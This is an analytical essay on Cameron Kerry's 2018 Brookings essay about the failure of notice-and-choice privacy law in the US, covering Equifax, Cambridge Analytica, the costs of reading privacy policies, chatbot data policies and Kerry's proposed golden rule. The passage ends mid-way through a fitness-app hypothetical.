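# Cameron Kerry's 2018 Brookings essay "Why protecting privacy is a losing game today"

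## What was Kerry responding to in 2018?

*Why protecting privacy is a losing game today* is an essay on American privacy law by Cameron F. Kerry, a lawyer and former Obama administration official. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published it on July 12, 2018. Kerry argues that people now generate data about themselves faster than they can track it or the law can adapt. He thinks the usual American remedy, in which companies publish privacy notices and leave people to decide, cannot close this gap. He wants Congress to pass a baseline law that sets minimum privacy rules for all personal data, whoever holds it.

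The title comes from the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Lucy takes a job wrapping candies on an assembly line, and when the line speeds up, she and her friend Ethel fall behind. "I think we're fighting a losing game," Lucy says. Kerry argues that consumers and the legal system are falling behind on privacy in the same way.

Kerry had worked on privacy policy in government. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2020), he was general counsel of the US Department of Commerce from May 2009 to September 2013, and acting secretary in June 2013. He led the task force behind the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, seven principles that the White House issued in 2012, and then worked on a bill to write them into law. The bill made little progress, and in the essay he calls the project "unfinished business". He acknowledged his stake more bluntly, writing "I have a dog in this hunt", in *Filling the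 gaps in US data privacy laws*, a summary that Brookings published the same day as the essay.

In December 2013 Kerry became a visiting fellow at Brookings and a visiting scholar at the MIT Media Lab. When he wrote the essay, he was also senior counsel at the law firm Sidley Austin, a position he held from September 2014 to February 2019. His practice there covered privacy, data security and government affairs. His CV includes a 2016 comparison of European and American privacy law, written with colleagues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, and lists a seat on the advisory council of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. In the essay he mentions MIT and describes himself as a lawyer, but does not name the firm. His background matters mostly for his account of what business wanted, because he had heard companies' views directly and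 had worked for some of the groups that represented them.

### A law for each kind of data

In 2018 the United States had no general law on what companies may do with personal data. It had sectoral laws, each covering one kind of data or one kind of holder. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Protection Law* (2019), a survey that Congress's own research staff prepared for its members, gives the details. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, for example, a bank must send customers a notice of its privacy practices and must keep their information secure. With some exceptions, it must also give them a chance to opt out before it shares that information with unaffiliated companies. Health records, children's data and credit reports have statutes of their own. The oldest of these laws date from the 1970s, when Congress was worrying about mainframe computers in the hands of banks and government.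 (Kerry gives 1974 as the date of the Fair Credit Reporting Act; Congress passed it in 1970.)

Kerry uses his smart watch to show the gaps between sectoral privacy laws. The main health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, covers his heart-rate data when he shares it with his doctor but not when he sends it to Strava, a fitness app. Most data from web searches, social media, online shopping and phone apps fell outside all of the sectoral laws.

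State breach-notification laws reached further, and in the spring of 2018 Alabama became the fiftieth state to adopt one. These laws require a company to tell people when it has lost control of their data, and Kerry credits them with making organizations take security seriously. They do much less to limit what data a company may collect or how it may use that data.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filled part of the remaining gap. Federal law forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC considers it deceptive for a company to handle people's data in ways that contradict its privacy policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency has brought hundreds of cases over unfair or deceptive data practices. Most ended in consent decrees, settlements in which the company agrees to specific changes.

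This method has limits. The FTC can seek civil penalties only from a company that has already violated an order or a trade rule, and the statute contains no private right of action, so individuals cannot sue over violations. The method also works best against companies that make promises, since the others have few commitments to enforce. The FTC sometimes went beyond enforcing explicit promises, as when it charged Sears with deception for telling customers that software would track their "online browsing" without disclosing how much of their internet activity it monitored.

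Cases about weak data security had also just become harder for the FTC. In *LabMD v. FTC*, a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a company to overhaul its data security, because the order set an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". In June 2018, a month before the essay, Kerry co-wrote a note for his firm's website under a headline saying that the decision "Casts Doubt on Decades of FTC Cybersecurity Enforcement Practices". He didn't mention the case in the essay, although it would have supported his argument.

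### Where notice and choice came from

Privacy policies mattered so much because American internet policy had made them people's main protection. Under this approach, called notice and choice or notice and consent, a company publishes what data it collects and how it uses that data. People count as having agreed when they tick a box or keep using the service.

Kerry traces the consent model to medicine. A doctor explains a treatment, or a researcher explains an experiment, often in person, and the patient or volunteer agrees or refuses. In the 1990s, he writes, policymakers brought this idea to the internet because they wanted the industry to grow without regulation. They hoped for a "market resolution" in which people would know what data a company collected and how it would process it, and could choose accordingly.

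The policy documents of the time support the part about the market. The Clinton administration released its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* on July 1, 1997, a date that the Niskanen Center (2017), a think tank, later marked as a turning point. The administration declared that "the private sector must continue to lead" and that governments should encourage self-regulation wherever appropriate. It accepted that government might properly protect privacy, but wanted any new law to follow a "decentralized, contractual model". Contract seems at least as plausible an origin for notice and choice as medicine, because a shopper who accepts a website's terms has only those terms to rely on, whereas a patient who signs a consent form still has a doctor who must act in the patient's interest.

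Senator John McCain told colleagues in *Senate Hearing 106-1147* that the FTC had found voluntary efforts were falling short. By 2000 the agency had recommended a law requiring notice, choice, access and security online. Congress passed no such general law, and even if it had, the remedy would have been more notice and choice, backed by law.

Kerry's last public speech as general counsel, *U.S. Commerce Department General Counsel Cameron F. Kerry Delivers Keynote Address* (2013), anticipates parts of the essay. He described the Clinton policy of the 1990s as "leaving the Internet alone to let it grow" and thought this was still the right premise. But he also said that notice and choice "no longer is sufficient", since nobody can practically read every notice. He urged Congress not to "wait for some data disaster to happen", and by the time he wrote the essay five years later, he had disasters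 to cite.

### Snowden, Equifax and Cambridge Analytica

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance of phone and internet traffic. Kerry recalls that the news stories showed the public what an agency can learn from metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. American companies whose logos appeared in the coverage faced suspicion at home and resistance from customers abroad. Apple, Microsoft and Yahoo fought the government in court, and Congress later curtailed the collection of telephone metadata.

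Kerry had dealt with the fallout from Snowden's disclosures while in office. In the 2013 speech, he defended the surveillance programs, citing an NSA analysis that the agency reviewed only 0.00004 percent of internet traffic, and admitted that bridging the gap with Europe on privacy had become harder. A commercial privacy law would not have stopped the NSA, but Kerry's essay treats the Snowden scandal as a precedent because it moved Congress to act. He asks whether Equifax and Cambridge Analytica could move Congress to act on commercial privacy.

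Equifax is one of the three big American credit-reporting agencies. The FTC (2019) later alleged that the company received a warning in March 2017 about a critical flaw in a database that handled consumers' credit inquiries. Its security team ordered staff to patch the vulnerable systems within 48 hours, but nobody made sure they did. Equifax did not discover that the database was unpatched until July. By then hackers had found administrators' credentials in plain text and moved through the network for months.

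Kerry puts the number of victims of the Equifax breach at "almost 146 million", which matches the 145.5 million that Equifax announced in October 2017 (Hackett, 2017, *Equifax Underestimated by 2.5 Million the Number of Potential Breach Victims*). In March 2018, the company added 2.4 million people who had lost less sensitive data, for a total of about 147.9 million (Axios, 2018, *Equifax announces 2.4 million more Americans affected in breach*), so Kerry's figure was already slightly low when his essay appeared in July.

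Kerry argues that the Equifax breach hit hard because it affected people who had never done business with the company and had no say in what it held about them. But according to the FTC, the hackers took sensitive data mostly from people who had bought Equifax products, such as credit scores or credit monitoring. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already required Equifax to protect its data, and the company's own privacy policy promised "reasonable physical, technical and procedural safeguards", so the FTC could bring a case under existing law. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to federal and state authorities and a fund for consumers. The breach is weak evidence that rules were missing, but it better supports another of Kerry's points, that punishing abuses afterwards does not prevent them.

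Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, was still in the news when Kerry wrote. In *Opinion of the Commission* (2019), Commissioner Noah Phillips described how the firm got its data. The bankrupt company never answered the FTC's complaint, so the commission accepted its staff's allegations as fact. In the summer of 2014, American Facebook users received a few dollars each to take a survey and let an app download their Facebook data. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran the app. He used the survey answers to train an algorithm that predicted personality from the pages a person had "liked", and his partners matched the resulting scores to voter records.

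Half of the participants at first refused to share their data. The organizers then added a promise that the app would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The app still collected their Facebook user IDs, which link directly to a person's profile. Facebook also let older apps such as Kogan's collect data on users' friends, so 250,000 to 270,000 participants gave the app access to profile data on 50 to 65 million other people.

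The Cambridge Analytica example bears more directly on notice and choice than Kerry's other two. The participants received a notice, and many refused until the organizers replaced it with a false one. Existing law could address that deception, and the FTC held Cambridge Analytica liable for it. The FTC also obtained a $5 billion penalty from Facebook, which had violated an earlier FTC order by misleading users about their control over their information. The participants' friends, however, had no dealings with the app, so they received no notice and had no chance to refuse.

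Kerry mistakenly writes that the firm obtained data on "some 87 million Americans". The number comes from Facebook's chief technology officer, Schroepfer (2018), who wrote in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* that Cambridge Analytica might have improperly received data on as many as 87 million users, most of them American. About 70.5 million of them were in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*, and the rest were in countries including Britain, Canada, Australia and India. Kerry therefore overstates the number of Americans by more than 16 million and treats an upper limit as an estimate. Phillips gives a much lower figure of at least 30 million identifiable US consumers. Kerry's argument would work equally well with any of these numbers.

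### Why business might accept a law

Earlier breaches had angered the public without leading to a federal privacy law. Kerry thought that this time companies had their own reasons to want one. States were passing separate laws on drones, license-plate readers, educational technology and net neutrality. About two weeks before the essay appeared, California enacted its Consumer Privacy Act to head off a ballot initiative.

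The California act went well beyond the sectoral model, covering nearly any information a business would collect from a consumer, according to the Congressional Research Service. Californians gained the right to know what a company collects about them, to stop it from selling the information and, in certain circumstances, to have it deleted. The state attorney general can seek up to $7,500 per violation, while consumers can sue only over certain data breaches. The act applies to any for-profit company that does business in California and meets fairly low thresholds, so it affected firms across the country. Kerry was unimpressed by its substance, which he saw as more transparency and consumer choice. But the act made a single set of federal rules look attractive to business.

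Kerry was also responding to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It covers nearly all personal data in the EU and applies to American companies that sell to people there or monitor their behavior. Kerry did not want the United States to copy it, but he noted that multinationals had spent two years preparing for it, and that after that a comprehensive American law "no longer looks as daunting". He added that more companies saw value in a common baseline that would reassure customers and restrain the worst operators.

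Kerry's evidence that companies had become more open to regulation is thin. He quotes Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg ("I'm not sure we shouldn't be regulated"), notes that Apple's Tim Cook believed self-regulation was no longer viable, and otherwise relies on his own reading of companies' incentives. Zuckerberg's hedged remark, made during a scandal, committed Facebook to very little. Companies' incentives also favor uniform rules more than strong ones. A company worried about fifty different state laws gains from any federal law that overrides them, even a weak one. By early 2019, the Congressional Research Service noted, some commentators were urging Congress to override the California act in this way, which lawyers call preemption.

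Kerry conceded that it would be difficult to give up some strong state laws and remedies in exchange for consistent rules, but he thought a strong enough federal baseline could make the bargain possible. Pressure from the states kept growing. By August 2025, at least 19 of them had adopted comprehensive privacy laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025), and Congress had still not passed one.

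## Why does the essay say notice and choice cannot work, and does the evidence agree?

Kerry starts with the quantity of data, citing an IBM estimate that people generate quintillions of bytes a day. He says that the world's digital information doubles every two years. Congress and the states wrote their privacy laws for the structured records that banks, agencies and businesses keep, and he doubts that lawmakers can amend those laws fast enough to keep up.

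Kerry gives a quintillion 30 zeros, but in American usage it has 18, so he overstates it by a factor of a trillion, as he did again in 2020. This error does no more damage to his argument than his misdating of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, because the argument depends on how fast the data is growing.

The law protects the readings from Kerry's smart watch when his doctor holds them but not when Strava does, although they would do the same harm in the wrong hands. Companies also keep expanding from one sector into another. Kerry mentions phone companies moving into entertainment and startups moving into credit.

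Combining data causes a further problem. American privacy laws mostly protect "personally identifiable information", such as Social Security numbers, but analysts can often link supposedly anonymous records to a person by putting several sources together. Bellovin (2018), in *Comments of Prof. Steven M. Bellovin*, a filing to the Commerce Department, gives the example of a navigation app. The place that someone leaves most mornings and returns to most evenings is probably home, so the app's operator can work out an address that nobody typed in. (Bellovin is a computer scientist at Columbia and a former chief technologist of the FTC.)

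Kerry then discusses "expectations of privacy", which courts use to decide what the law protects. Courts have often held that people can't expect information to stay private once they have given it to a third party, and by 2018 third parties held almost all personal information. In *Carpenter v. United States*, decided three weeks before the essay appeared, the Supreme Court ruled that law enforcement needs a warrant to obtain cell phone location records. In a passage that Bellovin quotes, the justices reasoned that carrying a phone is "indispensable to participation in modern society" and that a phone logs its location once it is switched on, so owners don't share their location voluntarily in any meaningful sense.

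*Carpenter* limits the government, and Kerry concedes that it will affect criminal cases, not commerce. He draws the broader lesson that expectations are a weak basis for privacy, because people expect less of it as surveillance spreads.

Kerry then turns to notice and choice. He writes that informed consent may have been practical twenty years earlier, but "it is a fantasy today". He argues that people encounter too many privacy policies, often on small screens, and that better drafting helps only so much, because simplifying a policy can mean leaving things out, and a complete policy can be too complex. Joanna Stern, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, tried to analyze all the privacy emails she received when the GDPR took effect. They stretched further than a football field when printed out, and she ended up scanning them for a few issues.

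Street cameras, store beacons that pick up phone identifiers and a friend's smart speaker all collect data without giving people a notice to read or a chance to refuse. Companies also know far more than their customers about what the data reveals, because they employ data scientists to find out. Kerry concludes that businesses largely set their own terms.

### Too much work, or impossible?

Kerry sometimes argues that making privacy choices takes more time and attention than people have, and at other times that people in some situations cannot choose at all. The difference matters because shorter notices, better defaults or helpful software might reduce the work of choosing, but they don't help someone who has no choice.

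The unread policies and Stern's football field support the claim about work. So does Kerry's story of Julia Angwin, a journalist who spent a year trying to leave no digital traces, using burner phones and a credit card in a false name. The street camera and the smart speaker support the stronger claim, as does the Cambridge Analytica case, in which the app collected data on participants' friends without asking them. Re-identification and the gap in knowledge support a version of it, because people who click "agree" cannot weigh a use of their data that the company itself has not thought of yet.

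The smart watch example and *Carpenter* give less support to either claim. They show that the law protects data inconsistently, which is a reason for baseline legislation, but Congress could pass a baseline law built entirely on consent. The growth of data is also weaker evidence than Kerry suggests. A security camera produces far more bytes than a bank form but doesn't require anyone to make more decisions.

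Kerry's conclusion is milder than his talk of fantasy and impossibility suggests. He calls transparency and consumer choice "an incomplete response", and the model legislation he co-wrote in 2020 kept consent for sensitive data.

### How long would the reading take?

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008), the best-known measure of the work involved, estimated how long Americans would need to read, once a year, the policy of every website they visited.

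They multiplied the time it takes to read a privacy policy by the number of sites a person visits in a year. To estimate the reading time, they counted the words in the policies of 75 popular sites. The policies ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, but a typical one had about 2,500, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They then used Nielsen's figures for March 2008 to estimate that a person visited 171 different sites a month, at home and at work. They cut the annual total by between a quarter and a third because people return to many of the same sites, which left 1,462 sites a year. At ten minutes each, reading the policies would take 244 hours a year, with a range from 181 to 304, or about 40 minutes a day. People spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online at the time. Skimming each policy for a single answer would still take 154 hours a year.

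The number of sites is the weak part of the estimate. The model uses 171, but Nielsen also reported that the average person visited 105 different sites that month across home and work. Using 105 would lower the total to about 150 hours. The discount for repeat visits is also a guess, because McDonald and Cranor had weekly and monthly data but not yearly data. Their estimate that the reading would cost the country $781 billion is even less reliable, since almost four-fifths of it comes from valuing time at work at twice the average wage.

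Some of the errors make the estimate too low. It covers only websites and predates the widespread use of phone apps, according to the University of Michigan's *How to create better privacy policies* (2017), in which the information scientist Florian Schaub argues that companies could write clearer notices. Even a much lower estimate of 150 hours is more than five times the time the average taxpayer spent on a federal return in 2000, so Kerry is right about the burden.

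### Do people try?

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested whether students read privacy policies by inviting 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could open the policy or skip it with a "quick join" option, and 74 percent skipped it. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read.

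Participants could not skip the terms of service, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on text that takes 15 to 17 minutes to read. The researchers had planted one clause that allowed NameDrop to share data with the NSA and employers, and another that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-three percent agreed to the terms, and 98 percent missed the clauses.

Older Americans are more likely than younger ones to claim that they read privacy policies, so Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney. Almost 78 percent skipped the privacy policy, half of those who opened it left within about 24 seconds, and 83 percent accepted the terms. Elsewhere in the survey, participants said they had spent more than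 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they joined.

The figures for missed clauses are less reliable than they appear. In the second experiment, the researchers asked participants to describe any concerns about the policies, and only four mentioned the kidney. Anyone who noticed the clause but didn't mention it, because they took it for a joke or wanted to finish a paid survey, would be counted as having missed it. Participants also had little at stake, because the researchers had told them they were evaluating the site before its launch and could have their accounts deleted afterwards.

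The reading times don't depend on what people chose to mention, and records of real visitors also suggest that few people read the terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, whose 2014 paper Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite, found that of more than 48,000 users of software companies' sites, fewer than 0.2 percent visited the terms of service.

Length only partly explains why people skip the policies. NameDrop's recruits called them a nuisance and praised the option to skip them. Obar (2016) therefore doubted that shorter or clearer policies would be enough. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner with the same title as the study, he called notice and choice "a great place to start, but a terrible place to finish" and suggested support services like those that help people file their taxes.

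Layout does make some difference, though. In a 2016 study by Steinfeld, which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also cite, almost 80 percent of people who saw only a link to a policy never clicked it. People who saw the 451-word text itself spent close to a minute on it. Kerry is probably right that the problem will persist however well companies design their notices, but a short text that appears without a click gets at least some attention.

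### What would a careful reader of chatbot policies learn?

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and their Stanford colleagues (2025) analyzed 28 policies, help pages and notices from six companies that offer AI chatbots: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six appear to train their models on users' chats by default. Anthropic had asked users to opt in until it announced in August 2025 that it would switch to training by default. The finding for Amazon is the least certain, because the company's written policies do not mention AI training and the team relied on a notice inside its chatbot.

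Ordinary users have little chance of finding this out for themselves if even specialists have trouble doing so. Companies often put the details in help pages or product notices instead of their main privacy policies, and King and colleagues had to work through six documents for OpenAI alone. Their account of Google is also inconsistent. The text describes no clear way to opt out of training, but the summary table records one.

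Anthropic keeps users' chats for five years by default, but for only 30 days if they opt out of training. Chatbot companies usually give business customers the protective setting by default, so they could clearly do the same for consumers. With chatbots, then, notice and choice is more burdensome than impossible, because the user is already typing at a screen and the company could ask them one clear question.

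The stronger claim holds for people who have never used a chatbot. Five of the six companies acknowledge training on public web data, which can include details about these people, who have received no notice. Opting out can also come too late, since a model may retain the effects of chats that a company has since deleted. The study covers what companies disclosed, mostly as of May 2025, and cannot establish what they did with the data.

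### What did Kerry add about AI?

None of this appears in the 2018 essay, which mentions artificial intelligence only twice, both times to warn that the GDPR might hold it back. Kerry took up the subject in a February 2020 Brookings paper on privacy and AI, where he argued that AI "magnifies" the ability to use personal information in intrusive ways because it makes analysis faster and more powerful. His main example was facial recognition, which draws on photographs from social media, driver's license registries and surveillance cameras.

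He went further on consent than before, writing that notice and choice had already become "meaningless" and would become "utterly impossible" for many AI applications. His example was the smart traffic signals and other sensors that self-driving cars would need. It is convincing for the same reason as his street camera example from 2018, but the argument applies much less well to chatbots.

The new material concerned discrimination. An algorithm can treat people differently by race or sex without anyone entering those facts, because other personal data can stand in for them. Kerry did not want a privacy law to take on every failing of AI, such as false positives, but he thought that harmful uses of personal data fell within its scope. He discussed four measures, none of which relies on consent:

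- Companies would disclose their significant uses of algorithmic decisions.
- People could ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affected them, with a human to review it.
- Companies would assess the risks before using an algorithm.
- Audits would check the results afterwards.

Kerry recommended combining them, with heavier requirements for more consequential decisions. He admitted that reconstructing how a machine-learning system reached a decision can be difficult or even impossible. This problem weakens the explanations and audits most.

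### What are notices still good for?

Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, accepts the case against consent but thinks critics are too quick to discard notice along with it. He argues that people need to understand a bargain thoroughly before consenting to it, because they usually give up rights and take responsibility for what follows. Someone who only wants to know whether a storage service sends files to outsiders needs to understand much less.

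Susser, a philosopher, imagines a country that already has substantive privacy rules and asks what notices could do there. They could alert people to a suspicious practice or let activists and others with special worries take extra precautions. They could also inform regulators and advocacy groups, who have the time and training to read them. Writing a notice can also lead a company to change its practices. Susser cites Peter Swire's finding that when the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act required financial institutions to send privacy notices, many traced their data flows for the first time and dropped some practices as a result.

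Kerry agrees with much of this. He says that regulators, journalists and advocates can measure a company's performance against its policy, although he considers the notices "functionally useless for most people". The evidence supports his view of how little notices help ordinary readers, at least in their present form, and it supports both his and Susser's view that experts can use them. King and colleagues could examine how six companies use chats only because those companies had published information about it. But Susser acknowledges that notices can also mislead people, some of whom take the mere existence of a privacy policy as a sign that their data is safe.

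In *Privacy Harms and the Effectiveness of the Notice and Choice Framework*, Reidenberg, Russell and colleagues (2014) examined ten years of federal class actions over online privacy, along with the FTC's cases, to see which wrongs a good notice could have prevented. They found that notice could address many cases of unauthorized sharing and secret collection, since collection is no longer secret once a company clearly describes it. Notice could not make up for poor security like Equifax's. This conclusion is more favorable to notice than Kerry's, but it assumes that the notice is complete and readable, and lawsuits only cover practices that somebody discovered.

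### Could people choose just once?

Most of the work comes from making the same decision on every site. If a browser could send the same refusal to every site, a person would make one decision instead of 1,462. Defenders of choice can therefore argue that Kerry has found a flaw in how companies ask for consent, not in choice itself.

Early attempts to automate privacy choices went badly. A standard called P3P let browsers compare a site's policy with the user's preferences, but McDonald and Cranor report that most users had never become familiar with it. Reidenberg and colleagues also judged "do not track" codes unsuccessful. A signal is more likely to work if the law requires companies to obey it, and California's privacy regulations now require businesses to honor opt-out signals such as Global Privacy Control. Bellovin proposed a similar system in 2018, a central registry of preferences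 modeled on the national Do Not Call list, so that people would have to refuse marketing emails only once.

This answers the claim about burden well. It does little to answer the stronger claim, because a browser setting cannot stop a street camera or a friend's smart speaker from collecting data. A right to stop a company from selling data also does not necessarily stop the company from using that data itself, for example to train a chatbot.

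### Does the diagnosis reach the GDPR?

Bellovin agrees with Kerry that "consent no longer works" and adds detail that the essay lacks. The data broker Acxiom held information on about 700 million people, but in the years around 2010 at most 342 people a year asked to see their files, and at most 16 a year provided enough information to get access. On the web, advertisers on a page have their own policies in addition to the site's, and they may pass the visitor on to other companies. Professionals at Vox Media once needed about an hour to trace the source of a single bad advertisement.

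Machine learning also makes notice and choice difficult in principle. Bellovin argues that these systems find correlations without explaining them, so a company cannot say whether a particular fact about a person contributed to a particular result. He therefore thinks it makes little sense to ask people to consent to each purpose for using their data.

Kerry traces notice and consent to five principles that a federal advisory committee set out in 1973, and he names the GDPR among the laws built on them. If the principles no longer fit the modern world, the European law has the same problem as the American ones. Kerry doesn't go that far, and his objections to the GDPR were different. The conclusion is also a little too strong because, as he points out, the regulation lets companies process data on grounds other than consent. It is awkward for Kerry too, since his Consumer Privacy Bill of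 Rights grew out of the same tradition.

Bellovin thinks restricting how companies use data is a promising alternative to notice and consent, but he sees several obstacles. Someone would have to define what counts as a separate use, and companies would push for broad categories. It is also unclear who should approve each use, since the people concerned can be hard to find years after a company collected their data. And as long as a company keeps the data, someone can steal it or put it to a new and harmful use. The First Amendment may be a harder obstacle. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court held that limits on how people may use information they possess can burden their right to speak. Bellovin fears that if companies could lawfully collect data without consent, mandatory limits on its use would fail in court. He suggests that people could instead give their data only to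 companies that promise to respect certain limits, and that the FTC could treat a broken promise as deception. So although Bellovin wants to phase out notice and consent, its replacement may need some form of consent to be legal.

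## What did Kerry propose instead, and what are the objections?

Kerry wanted Congress to return to the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which his task force had written. He proposed fixing parts of it and adding a golden rule of privacy, under which companies would put the interests of the people the data is about ahead of their own.

The bill of rights appeared in the White House's *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* (2012). It has seven principles:

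- individual control over what companies collect and how they use it
- transparency about privacy and security practices
- respect for the context in which people provided their data
- security
- access to personal data, and the chance to correct it
- focused collection, meaning reasonable limits on what companies collect and keep
- accountability, meaning measures to make sure that companies follow the other principles

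The task force deliberately kept these principles general. The FTC would work out what they required through individual cases. Companies, consumer advocates and officials would also negotiate codes of conduct for particular industries. No company would have to adopt a code, but the FTC could enforce it against any that did.

Kerry defended this design in *Comments of Cameron F. Kerry*, which he sent to the Commerce Department in 2014, after leaving office. He argued that technology moved too fast for detailed rules and that the department should "err on the side of uncertainty" when it drafted a bill. He didn't want the FTC to write detailed rules either.

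By 2018 Kerry admitted that the language on transparency had come out "sounding too much like notice-and-consent" and that the Commerce Department's trial codes had a "mixed record" of reaching consensus. One trial produced an agreement in the summer of 2013 on how mobile apps should explain their privacy policies, but according to the Associated Press' *White House drafts privacy bill, consumers push for more* (2015), it was unclear whether any companies had used it. The code was also meant to improve notices, which Kerry wanted the law to rely on less.

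### The 2015 draft

The White House released the *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act* in February 2015. The bill lists seven things that every privacy notice must cover, which supports Kerry's complaint about transparency.

The enforcement provisions were modest. The FTC could seek up to $35,000 for each day of a violation, or up to $5,000 for each affected consumer if it had warned the company first, but no penalty could exceed $25 million. Facebook later paid a penalty 200 times as large. Companies would face no civil penalties for anything they did in their first 18 months of handling personal data. State attorneys general could sue, but they could only ask a court to stop the practice unless the FTC joined the case. A company that followed an FTC-approved code would be safe from enforcement, and the FTC would have to presume that codes negotiated through the Commerce Department were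 strong enough.

Privacy advocates were angry that the draft bill would override most state privacy laws and would not let the FTC write general privacy rules. Flaherty (2015), in *White House introduces bill to protect consumer data privacy*, quoted Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, who called the draft "a big victory for the tech industry". The FTC thought the draft fell short of the 2012 goals, according to OFW Law's *Privacy Update White House Drops Draft Consumer Privacy Bill Splat*. Business disliked it too, and the Association of National Advertisers called it "a major step in the wrong direction", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy ‘Bill Of Rights’ Faces Attack From All Sides*.

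Three years earlier, Google, Intel and several advocacy groups had welcomed the principles. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, suspected the agreement was too good to be true, because each group could interpret "context" in its own way. Once the administration had to write the principles as law, the groups had something specific to disagree about.

### What is a context?

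Kerry considers respect for context the best part of the bill of rights, "an important conceptual leap". He credits the idea to Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of information ethics at New York University. She argues that people mind inappropriate flows of information more than losing secrecy or control. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the type of information, its subject, sender and recipient, and the terms under which it is shared. For example, a credit bureau may send a mortgage applicant's credit report to the bank because the applicant has signed a waiver, but sending the same report to the applicant's neighbor would be inappropriate.

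Nissenbaum would judge new kinds of information flow by their effects on everyone's interests, by values such as fairness, and by the purposes of the setting, rather than treat them as automatically wrong. Lax access to medical records, for instance, harms health care if it makes people avoid their doctors.

Helen Nissenbaum distinguishes four things that "context" could mean in the White House principle: a technology platform, an industry, a company's business model, or a social sphere such as medicine or education. She thinks the principle would change much only if context means a social sphere. If it means a company's business model, the company can justify almost any use of data by building its business around that use.

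The 2015 draft leaned toward the reading she feared. It listed 11 factors for judging context, and left room for others:

1. how often people deal directly with the company
2. the nature and history of those dealings
3. how well reasonable users would understand the company's practices, including through its notices
4. the company's range of products and brands, and how people use and benefit from them
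5. what the company knows about users' privacy preferences
6. the data it would foreseeably need to provide a service that someone requested
7. the data it would foreseeably use to improve or market that service
8. the data that businesses customarily keep as records
9. the age and sophistication of users
10. how far the data is exposed to public view
11. how far the data is obscured

A company can influence several of these factors, most obviously by writing a notice or making marketing a foreseeable part of its service. None of the 11 factors directly concerns who receives the data, which is central to Nissenbaum's theory.

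Daniel Weitzner, who designed the bill of rights with Kerry, argued in *How Cambridge Analytica, Facebook and Other Privacy Abuses Could Have Been Prevented* (2018) that respect for context would have stopped Cambridge Analytica. People had given their data for academic research, he wrote, so the firm would have needed their consent again before using it for politics. It also could not have collected data about their friends.

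This is persuasive as a reading of the 2012 principle. The 2015 draft, however, allowed a company to use data in ways that were unreasonable in context if it analyzed the risks, took reasonable steps to reduce them, and gave people timely notice and a way to limit their exposure. A prominent opt-out might have been enough. Cambridge Analytica did none of this, so it would have broken the law, but a more careful firm might have kept the political project going. The 18-month grace period might also have shielded a firm as young as Cambridge Analytica was in 2014.

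Weitzner contrasts the firm with Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, whose Facebook app could also access supporters' friend lists. He says Obama's supporters sent the messages themselves and the campaign never received a copy of the whole network. The difference is real, but the friends had not agreed to anything in either case, and a Republican official might have judged the context differently.

### Where the golden rule comes from

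In hindsight, Kerry thought the seven principles needed a "lodestar" to guide how regulators and companies applied them. He found support for his golden rule in several places:

- In their 1890 article on privacy, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis drew on cases in which courts imposed a duty of trust or confidence on people who had received secrets. A trustee must act for the beneficiary and avoid self-dealing.
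- Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, had proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers.
- Research ethics requires respect for the people studied, concern for their welfare, and justice.
- In his *Carpenter* dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that giving a company digital information may resemble a bailment, in which an owner hands over property for safekeeping, as at a coat check.
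- Under the GDPR, a company may process data for its own "legitimate interest" unless the interests and rights of the person concerned outweigh it.

These sources support versions of the golden rule that differ greatly in strength. A trustee has to put the beneficiary first, while a coat check only has to look after the coat. Legitimate interest is a weaker model still, because it lets the company's interest prevail unless something outweighs it. Kerry's wording follows the trustee's duty, but a few paragraphs later he asks only that companies use data in ways "consistent with" people's interests, which leaves much more room for profit. He also wants to borrow the core duty "without importing fiduciary law wholesale", but does not say which parts to leave out.

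Balkin had a constitutional reason for his version. Balkin (2015) introduced an article on information fiduciaries and the First Amendment. His theory is that the government has more freedom to regulate what companies do with information when they owe special duties to the people who gave it to them. Bellovin later saw the First Amendment as an obstacle to limits on the use of data.

### A fitness app and an insurer

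A hypothetical case shows how the approaches differ. A fitness app sells a runner's heart-rate readings to a life insurer, which then quotes her a higher premium. Partway down, the app's privacy policy mentions that it shares "wellness data" with partners.

The sale is probably legal under notice and choice. Federal health privacy law does not cover the app, the company disclosed the practice, and the runner accepted the policy. The FTC would have to argue, as it did against Sears, that the company deceived her by burying such a surprising practice in the policy.

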